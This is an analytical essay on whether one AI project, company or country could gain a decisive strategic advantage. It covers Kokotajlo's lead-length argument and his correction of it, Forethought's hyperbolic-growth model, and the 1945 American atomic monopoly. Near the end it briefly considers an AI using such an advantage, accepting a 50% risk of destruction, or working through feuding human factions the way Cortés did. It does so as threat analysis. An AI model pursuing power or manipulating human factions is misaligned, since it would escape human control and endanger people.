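Kokotajlo's 2019 argument doesn't require a sudden takeoff. It starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and tries to show that one project could still come to dominate. It has five steps:

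1. At several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years covers the same technological distance.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology today.
4. The leading project can keep its lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everybody else's published ones.
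5. One project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

Kokotajlo put the chance of this at over 30% if Christiano's description is right.

The evidence for the first step is military. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910, enough for roughly a 90% chance of winning a war between them. The matchup is hypothetical and he doesn't claim to be a historian, but the general pattern is plausible, since small, technologically advanced countries did conquer much larger ones.

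The fourth step is harder to defend. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, and failed. Kokotajlo argues that a company leaks less than an entire economy, and that spies can't work 10 times as fast just because AI does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't have its own atomic bomb until four years after the United States. A company would also need investors willing to fund it for years while it kept its best products off the market.

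Even a modest leak could matter. Kokotajlo imagines a lead that narrows from a year to six months during the takeoff. If technology is advancing 10 to 100 times as fast as before, a six-month lead equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the old pace. It reaches the 30-year mark only if the speedup is at least 60 times.

Kokotajlo later found that he had made a more basic mistake, confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the follower learns 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks, which is a three-year lead. If the follower then starts learning 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. If it gains 100 extra ideas a year that it can keep secret, getting the other 2,700 would take 27 years.

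The original argument still works if the two projects follow the same curve and share nothing, or if the follower relies on leaks that don't speed up. But if the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the follower gets those ideas too, and most of the acceleration helps both. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

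He kept part of the conclusion. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could hold it, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably gain one. He also expects leaks to speed up less than AI research, which makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, though he is unsure by how much.

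Christiano accepts that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns. So they disagree partly about politics, which measures of AI ability don't cover.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain a decisive lead without attacking or controlling anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader in AI could grow until it produces nearly all of the world's output.

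This could happen if AI and robots did all the work and growth became hyperbolic. In Forethought's simple version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y, so larger economies grow faster:

dY/dt = kY², so Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

The next table shows a leader with 60% of world output and a group of other countries with 40%. The leader and the group don't trade or share technology with each other. The leader's economy grows by 6% a year at first, and the group's by 4%.

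| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The others always remain 8.3 years behind the leader, but their share of world output eventually falls almost to zero. This argument requires super-exponential growth, which most economists don't expect.

Because countries can trade with each other, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output for a decisive lead. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

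Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if this cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would not change. With output doubling every year, the leader would return to its earlier output in about 19 months.

The strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that others can copy its technology. Robots and chips can be taken apart, and China and Japan both grew very quickly in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. Also, AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, and the resulting robots would be in those countries. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large,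 coordinated effort to block such sales. A small group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian states, might make that effort.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This would reduce leaks from laboratories, but the commenter doesn't explain how the country would keep rivals from studying the products it sells.

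A successful bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc, unless a shared ideology or a binding agreement holds them together.

If the leader runs out of improvements to make, the others eventually catch up and its share of world output falls again. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country could use a temporary lead to claim much of the rest. If it had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources, its share would no longer depend on staying ahead in technology. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything, since its rivals would have good reason to stop it.

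### What a capability ratio leaves out

Forethought sets military intervention aside, but a country that is about to become irrelevant might use its weapons while they still work. If it has 1,000 nuclear warheads and the leading country's AI can stop 99% of them, the ten that get through could still destroy ten cities. Even a leading country with a hundred times its rival's research ability might be unable to risk that, so the relevant measure is how many warheads would get through.

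Followers that combine may outweigh a leader that is far ahead of each of them. But Kokotajlo thinks sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because the research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would in effect be another project, and might gain a decisive advantage itself.

Sabotage can change a lead faster than research can. If a cyberattack or a damaged power supply stops the leader's work for four months, it loses a four-month lead, however large the ratio was. The leader may also sabotage its followers, so a forecast needs to cover both sides' defences.

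Then there is physical production. Forethought considers a company that controls almost all of the world's AI labour and owns $1 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company has nine months before a competitor catches up, its capital must double every month to overtake everybody else's:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

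Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate, the company would reach only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Forethought has since become more optimistic about faster doubling if a software-driven intelligence explosion comes first, because better AI could design better robots. But the company's advantage is mostly in cognitive work until somebody builds those robots.

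Finally, the leader has to be willing to act. A human project might refuse to take over the world, or use its power only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, as Kokotajlo suggests. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. One reason, illustrated by a commenter on KatjaGrace's post, is that few governments would accept a 50% chance of destruction in exchange for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might.

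All of these factors except willingness can also make a small lead decisive. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by local allies, hostages and disease. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could likewise work through human factions already fighting each other.

### The American atomic monopoly

Anyone who claims that a lead is decisive should answer questions about time, opponents and means. The table applies these questions to the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

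| Question | United States, 1945 |
|---|---|
| Who is ahead of whom, and in what? | One country is ahead of all others, in one weapon |
| How long will the lead last? | Four years, although nobody knew this at the time |
| What would the leader have to do to win? | Defeat the Soviet Union and stop every other country from building a bomb |
| Can it produce enough to do that in time? | Not at first, as it had only a few bombs |
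| What can the others do meanwhile? | Shoot down bombers, and advance into western Europe |
| Who would decide to act, and would they? | The American government, which did not |
| Could the leader make its advantage permanent? | Only by inspecting or controlling other countries for decades |

When only the United States had atomic bombs, the ratio of its capability to the Soviet Union's, measured in bombs, was infinite. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post thinks the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The reply is convincing for 1945, when American bombers would also have had to get past a strong Soviet air force.

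It is less convincing for 1948, because the United States had had three years to make more bombs and the Soviet Union still had none. The lead could have become decisive without the ratio changing. Whether it did depends on how many bombs the United States had by then, how many would have reached their targets, and how many the Soviet Union could have survived. The American government instead proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put atomic technology under an international organisation, but the Soviet Union refused.
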